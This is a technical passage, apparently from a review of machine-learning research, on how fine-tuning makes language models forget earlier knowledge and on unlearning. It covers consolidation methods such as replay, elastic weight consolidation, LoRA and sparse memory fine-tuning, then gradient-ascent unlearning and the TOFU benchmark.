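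To test whether the changing stream of training data causes forgetting, researchers saved the successful answers from GRPO runs and used them for SFT. They trained one copy of each starting model on the answers in their original order and another on the same answers in random order. They did this for six combinations of model and subject, with logic puzzles, mathematics and programming as the subjects. The original order produced more unrecovered loss in all six combinations and lower final accuracy in four. For Qwen2.5-3B on mathematics, the original order led to an unrecovered loss of 7.9 points and a final accuracy of 23.2 percent, compared with 3.6 points and 26.0 percent for random order.

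The original order also tended to reduce the range of problems the model could solve at all. In the same mathematics experiment, the model solved 51.9 percent of problems at least once in 64 attempts, compared with 59.4 percent after random ordering. An RL model can keep its scores on unrelated benchmarks while losing the ability to solve some problems in the subject it is being trained on.

Both copies learned from the same answers, so the order alone must explain the difference. But this was SFT on another model's successes, and it doesn't show how much of the forgetting in a live RL run has the same cause. Answers can't be put in random order during RL because the later ones do not exist yet. The researchers therefore mixed earlier successful answers into the current training data. This form of replay reduced forgetting in RL and widened the range of problems the models could solve, with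 final accuracy similar to or higher than that of standard RL.

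## Consolidation: adding knowledge while keeping the old

Shen, Milani and colleagues were consolidating the model when they mixed earlier successful answers into an RL run. In memory research, consolidation covers both replaying experiences (system-level consolidation) and making the neural connections that support a skill harder to change (synaptic consolidation). When a mouse learns a skill, some of these connections grow and stay enlarged for months, and the mouse forgets the skill if researchers erase those connections.

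For a language model that starts with weights θ₀, the aim is to find new weights θ that make the loss on new material as low as possible, subject to

*L*_old(θ) ≤ *L*_old(θ₀) + δ

where *L*_old is the loss on old material and δ is the damage the developer will tolerate. Ordinary fine-tuning has no such condition. Developers often cannot check it during training because they lack the original data. Consolidation methods therefore control something else, such as how far the weights move, what data the model sees, what it predicts or how large the training steps are.

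Protecting old knowledge is different from making new knowledge last. Suppose a company teaches a model its product catalogue in January and its travel rules in March. Protecting old knowledge in January keeps the model's mathematics intact, but the model may still forget the catalogue in March. Most experiments stop before a second round of training.

### Elastic weight consolidation

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, modelled elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on the synaptic process. While a network learns task B, EWC penalises each weight θᵢ for moving away from θᵢ(A), its value after task A:

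*L*(θ) = *L*_B(θ) + Σ (λ/2) · *F*ᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ(A))²

λ sets how much the old task counts relative to the new one. *F*ᵢ is the weight's importance, calculated as the average squared gradient of the log-probability of task A's data. Near a minimum of task A's loss, it approximates how sharply that loss curves upwards as the weight moves. The penalty works like a spring that is stiffer for more important weights.

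Suppose task B requires two weights to move by a total of 1, and their importances are 10 and 0.1. If the first moves by *a*, the penalty is (λ/2) · [10*a*² + 0.1(1 − *a*)²]. The penalty is smallest when 10*a* = 0.1(1 − *a*), so *a* is about 0.0099. The important weight makes about 1 percent of the move and the unimportant one 99 percent. The penalty is then about 0.05λ, compared with 1.26λ if each weight had moved by 0.5.

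EWC also solves the earlier two-weight example, in which only *w* affected task A. It assigns *v* zero importance, so *v* can move freely and training reaches the shared solution that plain gradient descent missed.

Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested EWC on a series of tasks in which a network had to recognise handwritten digits with their pixels shuffled, a different shuffle for each task. Ordinary training caused catastrophic forgetting. Penalising changes to every weight equally reduced the forgetting but prevented the network from learning the next task properly. With EWC, the network learned many tasks in sequence with only a modest rise in errors.

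EWC was also tested on agents trained on sets of ten Atari games. Without EWC, the total score stayed below 1, where 10 means human level on every game. Agents with EWC learned to play several games. These agents also had some weights specific to each game and replayed recent experience, so EWC was not their only protection against forgetting.

EWC is harder to use on language models because estimating each weight's importance requires old data. *A Deafening Silence* (Han, Song and Park, 2026) left it out of its comparison for this reason. Penalising changes to all weights equally needs no old data, but results are mixed. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used this equal penalty while teaching Qwen3-4B about TOFU's invented authors. The penalty cut the average drop on four general benchmarks from 9.6 to 5.4 points and left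 new-task accuracy at 83.5 percent. When Han and colleagues trained a Qwen model on Korean text, an equal penalty preserved old abilities only when the model learned less Korean.

### What LoRA saves and what it fails to learn

LoRA allows only weight changes that can be written as a product of two thin matrices. Biderman and colleagues summed up its effect in the title of a 2024 paper, *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*. Prashant and colleagues' results fit this description, as do those of Padmanabhan and colleagues on news-style documents. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in a small model trained on medical exam questions. The table gives changes in percentage points.

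| Model and new material | New-task gain: full / LoRA | Old ability tested | Change: full / LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B, medical questions | +5.4 / +4.6 | Trivia | −9.3 / −6.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news-style documents | +25.4 / +20.1 | IFEval | −14.9 / −4.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, invented authors | +30.0 / +28.8 | Four benchmarks | −9.6 / −7.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, invented authors | +30.5 / +29.2 | Four benchmarks | −9.0 / −5.3 |

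On the news-style documents, LoRA reduced the new knowledge learned by about a fifth and the loss on IFEval by two-thirds. The other differences in learning are small, and the one on medical questions is within the variation between runs.

LoRA is not always a good compromise between learning and retention. On Korean text, Han and colleagues found that it reduced forgetting by 12.0 percent and new learning by 27.1 percent. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with 205 million parameters learned less mathematics with LoRA than with ordinary fine-tuning and also forgot more. Restricting how much a model can learn therefore does not guarantee that it keeps what it knew.

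Part of LoRA's protection comes from a default setting that leaves the output layer frozen. When Han and colleagues trained that layer too, loss on old text rose by 2.820 nats (units of loss in natural logarithms) instead of 0.121. They used LoRA's usual learning rate, which was ten times the rate for full fine-tuning.

### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Sparse memory fine-tuning changes only a few weights at each step, choosing ones the model rarely uses for other text. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, applied it to a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory layer, which is a table of a million slots, each with a key and a value. For each token, the layer compares the model's internal activity with the keys, picks the best matches and combines their values. Each of four parallel lookups reads only 32 slots.

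Training every slot that a new text reads still causes forgetting, because some slots serve general purposes such as predicting grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore rank the slots with a formula from document search:

score(*i*) = [*c*(*i*) / Σ *c*(*j*)] · log[(*N* + 1) / (*n*(*i*) + 1)]

The first factor is slot *i*'s share of all reads in the current batch. *N* is the number of comparison batches, which contain ordinary web text, and *n*(*i*) is the number of those batches in which the model reads the slot. Suppose *N* is 1,000 and two slots each receive 1 percent of the current reads. If the model reads one slot in 999 comparison batches and the other in only nine, the first scores 0.00001 and the second scores 0.046. Training then changes only the highest-scoring slots (500 in the main experiment).

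The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, filling each batch with paraphrases of a single fact. They then tested it on Natural Questions, a separate set of factual questions. Its score fell by 89 percent with full fine-tuning, 71 percent with LoRA and 11 percent with sparse memory fine-tuning. The model scored above 0.7 out of 1 on the taught facts with all three methods.

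Some of the difference depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The sparse method used plain gradient descent (SGD), while the other two used AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight. With SGD, one LoRA run scored 0.58 on the taught facts and 0.09 on Natural Questions, compared with 0.14 on Natural Questions in runs that barely changed the model. That loss is much smaller than 71 percent, but the run also learned less. The sparse method still forgot less than the others when all three used AdamW.

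Lin and colleagues used a model pretrained with a memory layer, which most existing models lack. Gupta and colleagues added memory layers to Qwen2.5-0.5B and first trained them on 50,000 chat responses. The version that best protected old knowledge raised accuracy on the medical questions by 2.5 points and lowered trivia accuracy by only 0.4 points. The added layers made the model about 10 percent larger. Replacing parts of the original network with memory layers, instead of adding them alongside, caused heavy forgetting and brought almost no gain.

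Because this version learned only about half as much as LoRA, the comparison doesn't show which method forgets less for the same amount of learning. A LoRA run that stopped earlier might also have forgotten little. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports that a model with added memory layers learned quickly with minimal forgetting, while full fine-tuning learned little and badly damaged mathematical reasoning. The full fine-tuning baseline may have had unsuitable settings, since it did poorly at both learning and retention.

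### Replaying old text, real or generated

Replay adds old material to the training data. Marek and colleagues write the combined loss as

*L*_total = *L*_new + λ · *L*_replay

and compare two versions of the second term. One is the ordinary next-token loss on the old text. The other is KL(original model ‖ new model) on that text, which penalises the new model for changing its predictions. Unlearning methods use a similar term, called a retain loss, to protect the retain set.

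Developers rarely have the pretraining data of the models they fine-tune, but these models can generate a substitute. Marek and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct only the token that marks the start of a text. Although the model had been trained for chat, it produced text like its pretraining data, including summaries of medical trials, retellings of fairy tales and Python code. They then taught the model Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. With the KL term, its average score on three knowledge benchmarks hardly fell, whether the replay text came from the model or from another developer's pretraining data.

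The choice of loss mattered more when the replayed text came from another developer's data. With the ordinary next-token loss, replaying that text caused more forgetting than no replay at all. The researchers suggest that this loss made the model learn a second new body of text, whereas the KL term only trains it to keep its existing predictions.

The KL term seems to need replay text to work well. Han and colleagues tried a KL penalty without old data and found that it reduced both learning and forgetting. Padmanabhan and colleagues added a KL penalty to fine-tuning and got inconsistent results.

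Replay cannot help much if a model has no spare capacity for new knowledge. Marek and colleagues pretrained two versions of a 6-million-parameter model, one on 20 tokens per parameter and the other on 17,000, then taught them Spanish. With replay, the first improved in Spanish without getting worse in English. The second could improve in one language only by losing some of the other. Developers train small commercial models on tens of thousands of tokens per parameter, but it is unclear whether those models have as little spare capacity. Most of these experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer, and only the Verilog test used a model with a billion.

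### How much to replay, and when

Replaying even a little old data during training reduces forgetting. In Han and colleagues' experiments on Korean, using old text for 1 percent of the training data reduced forgetting by 27.7 percent in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 38.4 percent in OLMo-2-1B. Marek and colleagues usually processed one replayed sequence for every four new ones. Replay adds computation, but it also let their models use a high learning rate without heavy forgetting, so training reached its target sooner. Too much replay can make a model less able to learn new tasks, according to earlier work they cite.

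Developers can also vary when each old example returns. In Lu, He and colleagues (2026), *MSSR*, every example has a "memory strength" *m* that starts at 1 and decays as training continues:

*m*(next) = *m* · exp(−*h*)

The decay rate *h* is higher for examples with a high loss and lower for those the model has already reviewed. Replaying an example resets *m* to 1, and weak examples return more often. The gaps between replay sessions widen over time, as in the spaced repetition that people use to learn vocabulary.

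Lu and colleagues trained models with LoRA on 11 tasks in sequence. The table gives final scores on five of them, in the order the models learned them. Fixed replay uses old examples at regular intervals.

| Task | Qwen2.5-7B: none / fixed / MSSR | Llama-3.1-8B: none / fixed / MSSR |
|---|---|---|
| News topics | 62.2 / 76.4 / 78.1 | 78.1 / 76.8 / 78.7 |
| Reading comprehension | 70.6 / 72.3 / 74.2 | 76.0 / 77.2 / 80.0 |
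| Science questions (ARC) | 38.5 / 43.2 / 56.9 | 59.8 / 57.6 / 69.2 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 54.0 / 70.6 / 74.8 | 53.2 / 62.6 / 65.1 |
| Hardest competition mathematics | 37.6 / 38.3 / 39.8 | 30.2 / 32.9 / 36.3 |

On school mathematics, most of the benefit came from replay itself rather than the schedule. The schedule helped most on ARC, where it gained 12 to 14 points over fixed replay. Many of its other gains were only one or two points. It took about 5 percent more time than fixed replay and worked best when replay started at 10 to 20 percent of the data.

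### Context distillation

Replay protects old knowledge with a separate loss term, while context distillation changes how the model learns new material. Given a passage with new information, a teacher model predicts the text that follows. A student model learns to make the same predictions without the passage.

Padmanabhan and colleagues' version, Distillation via Split Contexts (DiSC), needs only documents. It splits each document at several sentence boundaries. At each split, the teacher, a frozen copy of the original model, reads everything before the next sentence, and the student reads only that sentence. Training minimises

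KL(teacher, with earlier text ‖ student, without it)

over the sentence's tokens. Suppose a document reports that a museum has moved to Bergen and the next sentence begins "Visitors to". The teacher gives "Bergen" a high probability because it has read about the move. The student has to give it a high probability from its weights alone. Where the earlier text makes no difference to a prediction, the teacher gives the student no reason to change.

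Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) also uses a better-informed copy of the model as teacher, but its student has to generate answers during training. DiSC uses the document's own sentences, so it doesn't have to generate text and needs only one pass each through the teacher and the student.

To compare DiSC with ordinary fine-tuning, the researchers chose the learning rate that added the most new knowledge while limiting losses in instruction following, mathematics and programming to about 5 points each. These are the results on the news-style documents, which contradict facts the models had learned.

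| Model | New knowledge: start / ordinary / DiSC | Change on IFEval: ordinary / DiSC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 26.4 / 38.5 / 42.3 | −3.0 / −2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 15.5 / 36.3 / 44.2 | −4.0 / −3.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 20.1 / 33.9 / 44.9 | −3.2 / −6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 16.3 / 32.6 / 37.4 | −1.8 / −2.3 |

DiSC taught every model more, with broadly similar forgetting, though Llama's loss on IFEval was larger than intended. Ordinary fine-tuning also caused far less forgetting here than the 14.9-point loss in Qwen2.5-7B when the researchers chose the learning rate based on new knowledge alone. This difference supports Joshi and colleagues' argument about learning rates. Even with DiSC, the models answered fewer than half of the questions about the new documents correctly.

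### Smaller steps when the loss is high

FINCH, the method that Prashant and colleagues propose, leaves the training data and the loss unchanged and adjusts only the learning rate:

η = min(η_base / √*L*, η_max)

where *L* is a running average of the training loss. If the loss falls from 4 to 0.25, the learning rate rises from half of η_base to twice η_base, unless it reaches the cap first. Ordinary schedules usually do the opposite, reaching their highest rate early and then lowering it.

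The rule comes from an upper limit on how much the loss on old tasks can rise in one step:

Δ*L*_old ≤ *C*₁ · η · √*L* + *C*₂ · η² · *L*

*C*₁ and *C*₂ are constants that depend on the network. A step changes the weights by the learning rate times the gradient, and the gradient is at most a constant times √*L*. A high loss therefore allows a larger, potentially more damaging step. Dividing the learning rate by √*L* keeps the main term constant.

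Prashant and colleagues tested FINCH on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3-8B with three kinds of new material: facts about TOFU's fictional authors, chemistry questions and instructions in Galician. Across the six combinations of model and material, the average benchmark changes added up to a loss of 61.9 points with ordinary fine-tuning and 3.9 with FINCH, a reduction of about 93 percent. Both methods reached similar accuracy on the new tasks.

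Gains and losses partly cancel out in that average. After Llama learned about the invented authors, its average fell by only 1.2 points, but its score on one commonsense test fell by 4.2. Other kinds of reliability also suffered less than after ordinary fine-tuning. When Qwen learned the same facts, its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 2.6 points instead of 13.9. The error in its stated confidence still rose by 9.1 points, instead of 14.7.

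The theory only partly explains these results. The proof assumes SGD, but the experiments used AdamW, which largely cancels the size of the gradient, so a high loss need not produce a large step. The researchers also chose settings for the ordinary runs by accuracy on the new task, which Joshi and colleagues showed can make SFT seem to cause more forgetting than it must. On Qwen, a fixed low learning rate reached only 65.8 percent accuracy on the new task, compared with 83.3 percent for FINCH, but a different combination of learning rate and batch size might have narrowed the gap.

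### Tokens that the new data never use

Han and colleagues' experiments trace much of the forgetting in some models to a side effect of the Adam family of optimisers, which includes AdamW. Every token has an output embedding, a row of weights that the last layer multiplies by the model's internal activity *h* to get the token's logit. The gradient for this row is

(*p* − *y*) · *h*

where *p* is the token's predicted probability, and *y* is 1 if the token comes next and 0 if it does not. A token that appears in the new data receives pushes in both directions. A token that never appears always has *y* = 0, so every step pushes its logit down slightly. In Korean text, this happens to many of the tokens that the model needs for English and code.

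With plain gradient descent, such tiny gradients would hardly matter. Adam, however, divides a running average of the gradient by a running estimate of its size:

step = η · *m* / (√*v* + ε)

If the gradient keeps the same value *g*, then *m* is *g* and √*v* is the size of *g*, so the step is close to η even when *g* is small. The constant ε is normally 10⁻⁸, which is too small to prevent this for a gradient of 10⁻⁷, where the step is still 91 percent of η. Raising ε to 10⁻⁴ cuts that step to 0.1 percent of η. A gradient of 10⁻⁴, which a frequent token might have, still gives a step of half η.

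The researchers tested how much these rows contribute by training models on Korean and freezing one group of weights at a time. Freezing the output-embedding weights with the smallest gradients removed 31 to 51 percent of the forgetting in five of six models without reducing what the models learned. In the sixth, Pythia-160M, the usual learning rate caused a general collapse. Freezing the corresponding input embeddings made almost no difference.

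Their fix raises ε to 10⁻⁴ for the output layer alone. It removed 39.4 to 67.9 percent of the forgetting in seven models with up to 12 billion parameters, and the models learned Korean at least as well as without it. These figures are averages of two or three runs per model. With six runs, the reduction for Pythia-410M fell from 43.8 to 32.7 percent, and the fix helped little in two of them. Combining the fix with 1 percent replay removed 79.8 percent of the forgetting in Qwen2.5-0.5B.

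The fix helps much less when the new data use familiar vocabulary. When two Pythia models were fine-tuned on English instructions from Alpaca, the fix removed only 5.6 and 14.6 percent of the forgetting. Developers can estimate the risk of forgetting in advance by measuring the share of the old text made up of tokens that are rare in the new data. For Pythia-410M, this share was 34 percent when the new data were mathematics, 56 percent for code and 63 percent for Korean, and forgetting increased in the same order.

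Attempts to repair the output embeddings after training failed. The affected rows had drifted partly in a common direction, but removing some of this drift reversed at most 4.6 percent of the forgetting. Removing all of it reduced what the models had learned by 8 to 134 percent, and in the worst case left a model worse at Korean than before training. Han and colleagues found that other changes in the same rows had been compensating for the drift, so removing the drift alone did more harm than good. Abro and Tahir had more success with a repair that worked on the whole network after a different kind of fine-tuning, so the two results don't conflict.

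### Merging old and new models

Developers can also average the weights of the old and new models, which takes no further training. In its simplest form, merging computes

θ_merged = α · θ_old + (1 − α) · θ_new

Harmon and colleagues merged three trained models with the versions they had started from and found that this did not reliably reduce forgetting. Mixing in even a little of the old model made Qwen2.5-Coder-7B perform worse and OpenThinker3-7B much worse. OpenThinker-7B improved slightly overall but got some questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly.

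Averaging two models' weights can fail because the models may perform the same task in incompatible ways. Suppose a task requires the product of two weights to be 1. The pairs (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both solve it, but their average, (0, 0), does not. Harmon and colleagues suspect that their models had moved too far from their starting points. They also merged only two models at a time, while successful studies often merge eight or more.

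Merging sometimes works, as it did in Abro and Tahir's experiments, but it made forgetting worse in Prashant and colleagues' tests. Qwen3-4B lost an average of 15.7 points on the general benchmarks after merging, compared with 9.6 after ordinary fine-tuning.

### Whether newly taught facts last

Later training can damage a newly learned fact like any other knowledge. EWC adds a second penalty after task B, so that the two penalties protect tasks A and B during training on task C. Replay can also protect all the earlier tasks if the developer adds each new task to the old material. Marek and colleagues taught a very small model to add, then to reverse digits, sort them and do a second kind of addition. Before each new task, the current model generated examples of the earlier ones for replay. Accuracy on all four tasks stayed high, whereas without replay the model forgot each task as it learned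 the next.

In larger models, new knowledge often fades without such protection. Lu and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 11 tasks in sequence, with school mathematics sixth. Without replay, its final mathematics score was 54.0, about 21 points lower than with their schedule. Zheng and colleagues' model likewise lost access to facts about invented people, though most could still be recovered.

Lin and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Their models scored above 0.7 on 1,000 facts learned one after another, so many of the facts must have survived later updates. Full fine-tuning also reached this level, but the model lost most of its performance on Natural Questions, so a method can retain new facts without preserving what the model knew before. However, all the new facts were trivia of the same kind, and the overall score doesn't separate early facts from late ones.

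The main tests of DiSC, FINCH and the output-layer fix each used one body of new material. They show that these methods can protect a model's existing knowledge, but not that the new knowledge would remain after another round of fine-tuning. To find out, researchers could use each method to add a set of facts to a model, fine-tune the model on an unrelated task and then test it on the facts again.

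## Gradient ascent: training a model away from its data

Consolidation protects what a model knows. The simplest method of unlearning, gradient ascent (GA), does the opposite by reversing the sign of ordinary training. Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022), in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, introduced it as a way to make language models forget particular passages. For answers *y* to prompts *x* in the forget set, the prediction loss is

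*L*_F(θ) = −E[log π_θ(*y* | *x*)]

and each step moves every weight in the direction that raises this loss:

*w*(new) = *w*(old) + η · ∂*L*_F/∂*w*

This is the same as gradient descent on −*L*_F, which is how most papers write the GA loss.

### Early success with a few passages

Jang and colleagues tested the method on GPT-Neo models, using 200-token passages that the models had largely memorised in pretraining. They unlearned 32 passages at once and stopped when the model reproduced them no better than text it had never seen. In the table, "memorised" is the share of the passages' tokens that the model predicts correctly from the preceding text. The dialogue score measures how much the model's replies overlap with reference replies.

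| GPT-Neo size | Memorised (%) | Nine classification tests (%) | Four dialogue tests | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 77.4 → 27.4 | 43.4 → 39.9 | 9.4 → 2.6 | 17 |
| 1.3 billion | 92.2 → 30.4 | 49.8 → 49.7 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 14 |
| 2.7 billion | 93.4 → 31.0 | 52.3 → 51.9 | 11.5 → 11.1 | 11 |

The largest model lost little of its ability to hold a conversation, but the smallest lost most of it. The damage also depended on the kind of text. After ten passes over eight passages, the 1.3-billion-parameter model's average classification score fell by 0.4 points when the passages were emails and by 4.5 points when they were patent backgrounds.

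Unlearning 128 passages at once damaged models of every size. Unlearning the same passages in four groups of 32, one group after another, did almost no damage. One possible reason is that training on a large group continues until the average passage is forgotten, which adds training steps on passages the model has already forgotten.

### Why ascent does not undo training

Zhang and colleagues give the usual rationale for gradient ascent, that raising the loss on the forget set approximately "reverts" the training that lowered it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) rejects this because the effect of each training step depends on the steps before it. By the time unlearning begins, later training has built on the data to be forgotten.

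A model with one weight *w* shows the problem. Suppose the loss is (*w* − 1)² on a forget example and (*w* − 2)² on a retained one, and the step size is 0.25. Starting from 0, a descent step on the forget example moves *w* to 0.5, and one on the retained example moves it to 1.25. Retraining without the forget example would move *w* from 0 to 1. An ascent step on the forget example instead moves *w* from 1.25 to 1.375, further from the retrained value. The forget example's gradient has changed sign between 0 and 1.25, so ascent moves *w* in the same direction as the original descent step.

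In this example the retrained model also has zero loss on the forget example, although it never saw it. Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont and colleagues (2025), in *Ascent Fails to Forget*, show why this matters when the forget set is a random sample of the data. The retrained model's accuracy on the forget set and on new test data then differ by ε or more with probability at most

2 · exp(−2*n*ε²)

where *n* is the size of the forget set. For 1,000 examples, the difference is below 5 percentage points at least 98.6 percent of the time. A good classifier should therefore still get most of the forgotten examples right, and making it fail on them moves it away from the retrained model.

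Invented biographies are different, because nobody can guess a fictitious author's birthplace. But most of the words in an answer are predictable without knowing the author. In "Carmen Montenegro predominantly writes in the genre of Historical Fiction", only the last two words state her genre. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of the whole sentence, including the grammar that the model uses in other text.

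A retrained model may also have learned something that the original did not. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) analyses a toy problem in which an easy shortcut predicts the label for all the data. A second feature predicts the label for the retained data, but a small forget set cancels out this signal, so the original model learns only the shortcut. The retrained model comes to rely on the second feature. GA eventually reaches the retrained model's balance between the two features, but it can take nearly as long as retraining.

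### The push that never fades

Ordinary training pushes the correct token's logit up with a strength of 1 − *p*, where *p* is the token's probability. GA pushes it down with the same strength:

| Probability of the answer | Loss | Push on its logit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 | 0.99 |
| 0.0001 | 9.21 | 0.9999 |

Gradient ascent pushes harder on an answer as the model forgets it, whereas ordinary training pushes less as the model learns it. If a batch contains one answer with probability 0.99 and another with probability 0.01, gradient ascent pushes 99 times as hard on the second, which the model has already forgotten.

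The loss also has no upper limit, so training never converges. Once *p* is close to zero, every step pushes the logit down by almost the same amount. Zhang and colleagues call this linear divergence, since the distance from the original model can grow in proportion to the number of steps, and they prove it for a simple classifier. Because the weights are shared, the changes soon spoil predictions on other text. This leads to catastrophic collapse, in which the model's general ability quickly drops to zero and its answers turn into gibberish.

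Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, followed this process step by step with a measure they call the G-effect:

*e* = ∇*R*(*D*) · ∇*L*_GA(*D*_F)

*R*(*D*) is the model's loss on the data *D* that researchers want to check, and *L*_GA is −*L*_F. A small gradient-descent step of size η on *L*_GA changes *R* by about −η*e*, where *e* is the dot product of the gradients of *R* and *L*_GA. If those gradients are (1, 0) and (−2, 3), *e* is −2, and a step of size 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.02. For unlearning to succeed, *e* must be strongly negative on the forget set and zero or positive on all other data.

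When the researchers applied gradient ascent to Llama-2-7B for about 60 steps, *e* on the forget set fell from near zero to about −350,000. It fell similarly on other data, so the damage was about as large as the intended effect. Most of the damage occurred between steps 20 and 40, and it was greatest in the layers nearest the input. Before step 20, the effect on the forget set could exceed the damage on other data.

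Wang and colleagues attribute the enormous G-effect to a factor of 1/*p* in the gradient, since ∇log *p* = (1/*p*) · ∇*p*. This factor passed 10¹⁷ at around step 30, but it overstates the problem because the derivative of *p* with respect to the logit is *p*(1 − *p*). Multiplying that by 1/*p* gives 1 − *p*, which cannot exceed 1. The G-effect must therefore also reflect how strongly the weights were affecting the logits by then. The training also capped the overall size of the gradient, so the actual steps were far smaller than these figures suggest.

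### The TOFU benchmark

Most research on gradient ascent in language models now uses TOFU, a dataset of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) invented the people so that they would know exactly where a model had learned each fact. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each author. In a first attempt, most of them were born in the 1970s and wrote books with words like "echoes" and "whispers" in the title, so the researchers set each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' jobs in advance.

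The three tasks are to forget 2, 10 or 20 authors (1, 5 or 10 percent), which means 40, 200 or 400 questions. According to *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025), the tests of remaining knowledge use 400 questions about retained authors, 100 about real authors and 117 about world facts. The compute used for unlearning may grow only in proportion to the size of the forget set, which rules out retraining. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses the benchmark and its two main measures, forget quality and model utility.

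Forget quality starts from the truth ratio, calculated for each question in the forget set:

*R*_truth = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a paraphrased correct answer

The probabilities are adjusted for length. For Carmen Montenegro, the paraphrased correct answer gives her primary genre as historical fiction, and one wrong answer gives it as romance. If the correct answer has an adjusted probability of 0.4 and the wrong ones average 0.1, the ratio is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. If a model assigns similar probabilities to correct and wrong answers, the ratio is near 1.

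A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test then compares the unlearned model's truth ratios with those of the retrained model. The test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, and its *p*-value is the forget quality. A value below 0.05 means that the two distributions differ significantly. A higher value counts as a pass, though it does not prove that the models are the same.

The test is much easier to pass on small forget sets. By Maini and colleagues' formula, a model fails on 40 questions only if the gap exceeds about 0.30, but the threshold drops to 0.14 on 200 questions and 0.10 on 400. Forget quality is therefore not comparable between the 1 percent and 10 percent tasks. Even the original Llama-2-7B, which had not been trained on any of the authors, scored 0.165 on the 1 percent task, 0.030 on the 5 percent task and 0.003 on the 10 percent task. It probably failed the larger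 tasks because it had not learned the style of the answers from the retained authors.

Model utility is the harmonic mean of nine scores. Each of the other three sets of questions contributes three scores: the probability of the correct answer, the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one, and a version of the truth ratio in which higher is better. A single bad score pulls the harmonic mean down sharply. Eight scores of 0.8 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.71 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

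### Gradient ascent on TOFU

Maini and colleagues tried gradient ascent (GA) and three other methods on Llama-2-7B and Phi-1.5. On the 1 percent task, utility held up fairly well, but no method reached a forget quality of 0.05, even after ten epochs with Phi-1.5. On the larger tasks, GA sometimes came close to the retrained model in forget quality, but by then the model was unusable.

Zhang and colleagues tested Llama-2-7B-Chat after every step and found a brief success on the 1 percent task, where forget quality peaked at the sixth step and then fell drastically. On the 5 and 10 percent tasks, forget quality also rose and fell, but its average over five runs never reached 0.05.

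Some models began to produce gibberish after only two epochs. One Llama model that had also been trained with a KL term answered a question about an invented author's future plans with "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running". Jang and colleagues' 1.3-billion-parameter model had memorised a list of a publisher's addresses and could complete it from the first 100 tokens. After unlearning, it reproduced only about 3 percent of the rest, and its continuation included "Level one: Just right. Level two: Great. Level three: Awesome."

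Maini and colleagues warn that a model that outputs gibberish can score well on forget quality, because it may give correct and wrong answers similar probabilities. But a model with random weights failed their test on the 10 percent task, with a *p*-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. Its truth ratios do not vary from question to question as the retrained model's do. A collapsing model may therefore match the retrained one for only a few steps, which would fit the brief peaks that Zhang and colleagues saw.

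### Knowing when to stop

If GA passes close to the retrained model on its way to collapse, a developer could stop it there. With the same two losses, (*w* − 1)² and (*w* − 2)², a model fully trained on both examples ends at *w* = 1.5, and one trained only on the retained example ends at 2. Ascent on the forget example, with a step size of 0.25, moves *w* from 1.5 to 1.75, 2.13, 2.69 and 3.53. The best place to stop is after the second step, but choosing it requires knowing the retrained model's value, which unlearning is meant to avoid computing.

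Zhang and colleagues found that the best stopping time varied from case to case with no discernible pattern. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues had the same difficulty with image classifiers. They compared 100 unlearned models with 100 retrained ones for each of many settings, and most settings either barely changed the model or broke it. A few runs appeared to succeed when the model had to forget only ten random images, but finding them meant choosing the learning rate and stopping time after seeing the results. Models also unlearn different examples at different speeds, so one stopping time may not suit them all.

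Jang and colleagues' rule doesn't need a retrained model because it compares the passages with the average for unseen text. That average can be wrong for a particular passage. For example, a model retrained without one copy of a standard software licence would still predict it well from the many other copies, so the rule would make the original model forget too much.

Setting a target for the loss is also unreliable, because models with nearly the same loss can behave differently. *Loss is Not Behavior* (Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail, 2026) tested four methods for making small image models forget one class of digit. Each combined gradient ascent, or a variant of it, with training on retained data. The average loss on the forgotten digits was between 4.37 and 4.40 for all four methods, but the distance between their outputs and those of a model retrained without the digits varied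 58-fold.

### Adding a retain loss

The most common repair trains on retained data at the same time. With a weight ρ on the forget loss, the combined loss is

*L* = *L*_R − ρ · *L*_F

where *L*_R is the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set. This retain loss gives the model a reason to keep its grammar and its other facts. Maini and colleagues set ρ to 1, use one retained example for each forget example and call the method gradient difference. It did better than plain GA on TOFU.

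The retain loss slows the collapse but does not remove its cause, which is that *L*_F can grow without limit. Suppose the retain loss is 0.1 and the forget loss is 5, for a total of −4.9. If the retain loss rises to 10, which is about as bad as guessing at random among 22,000 tokens, and the forget loss rises to 50, the total falls to −40, which counts as an improvement even though the model is ruined.

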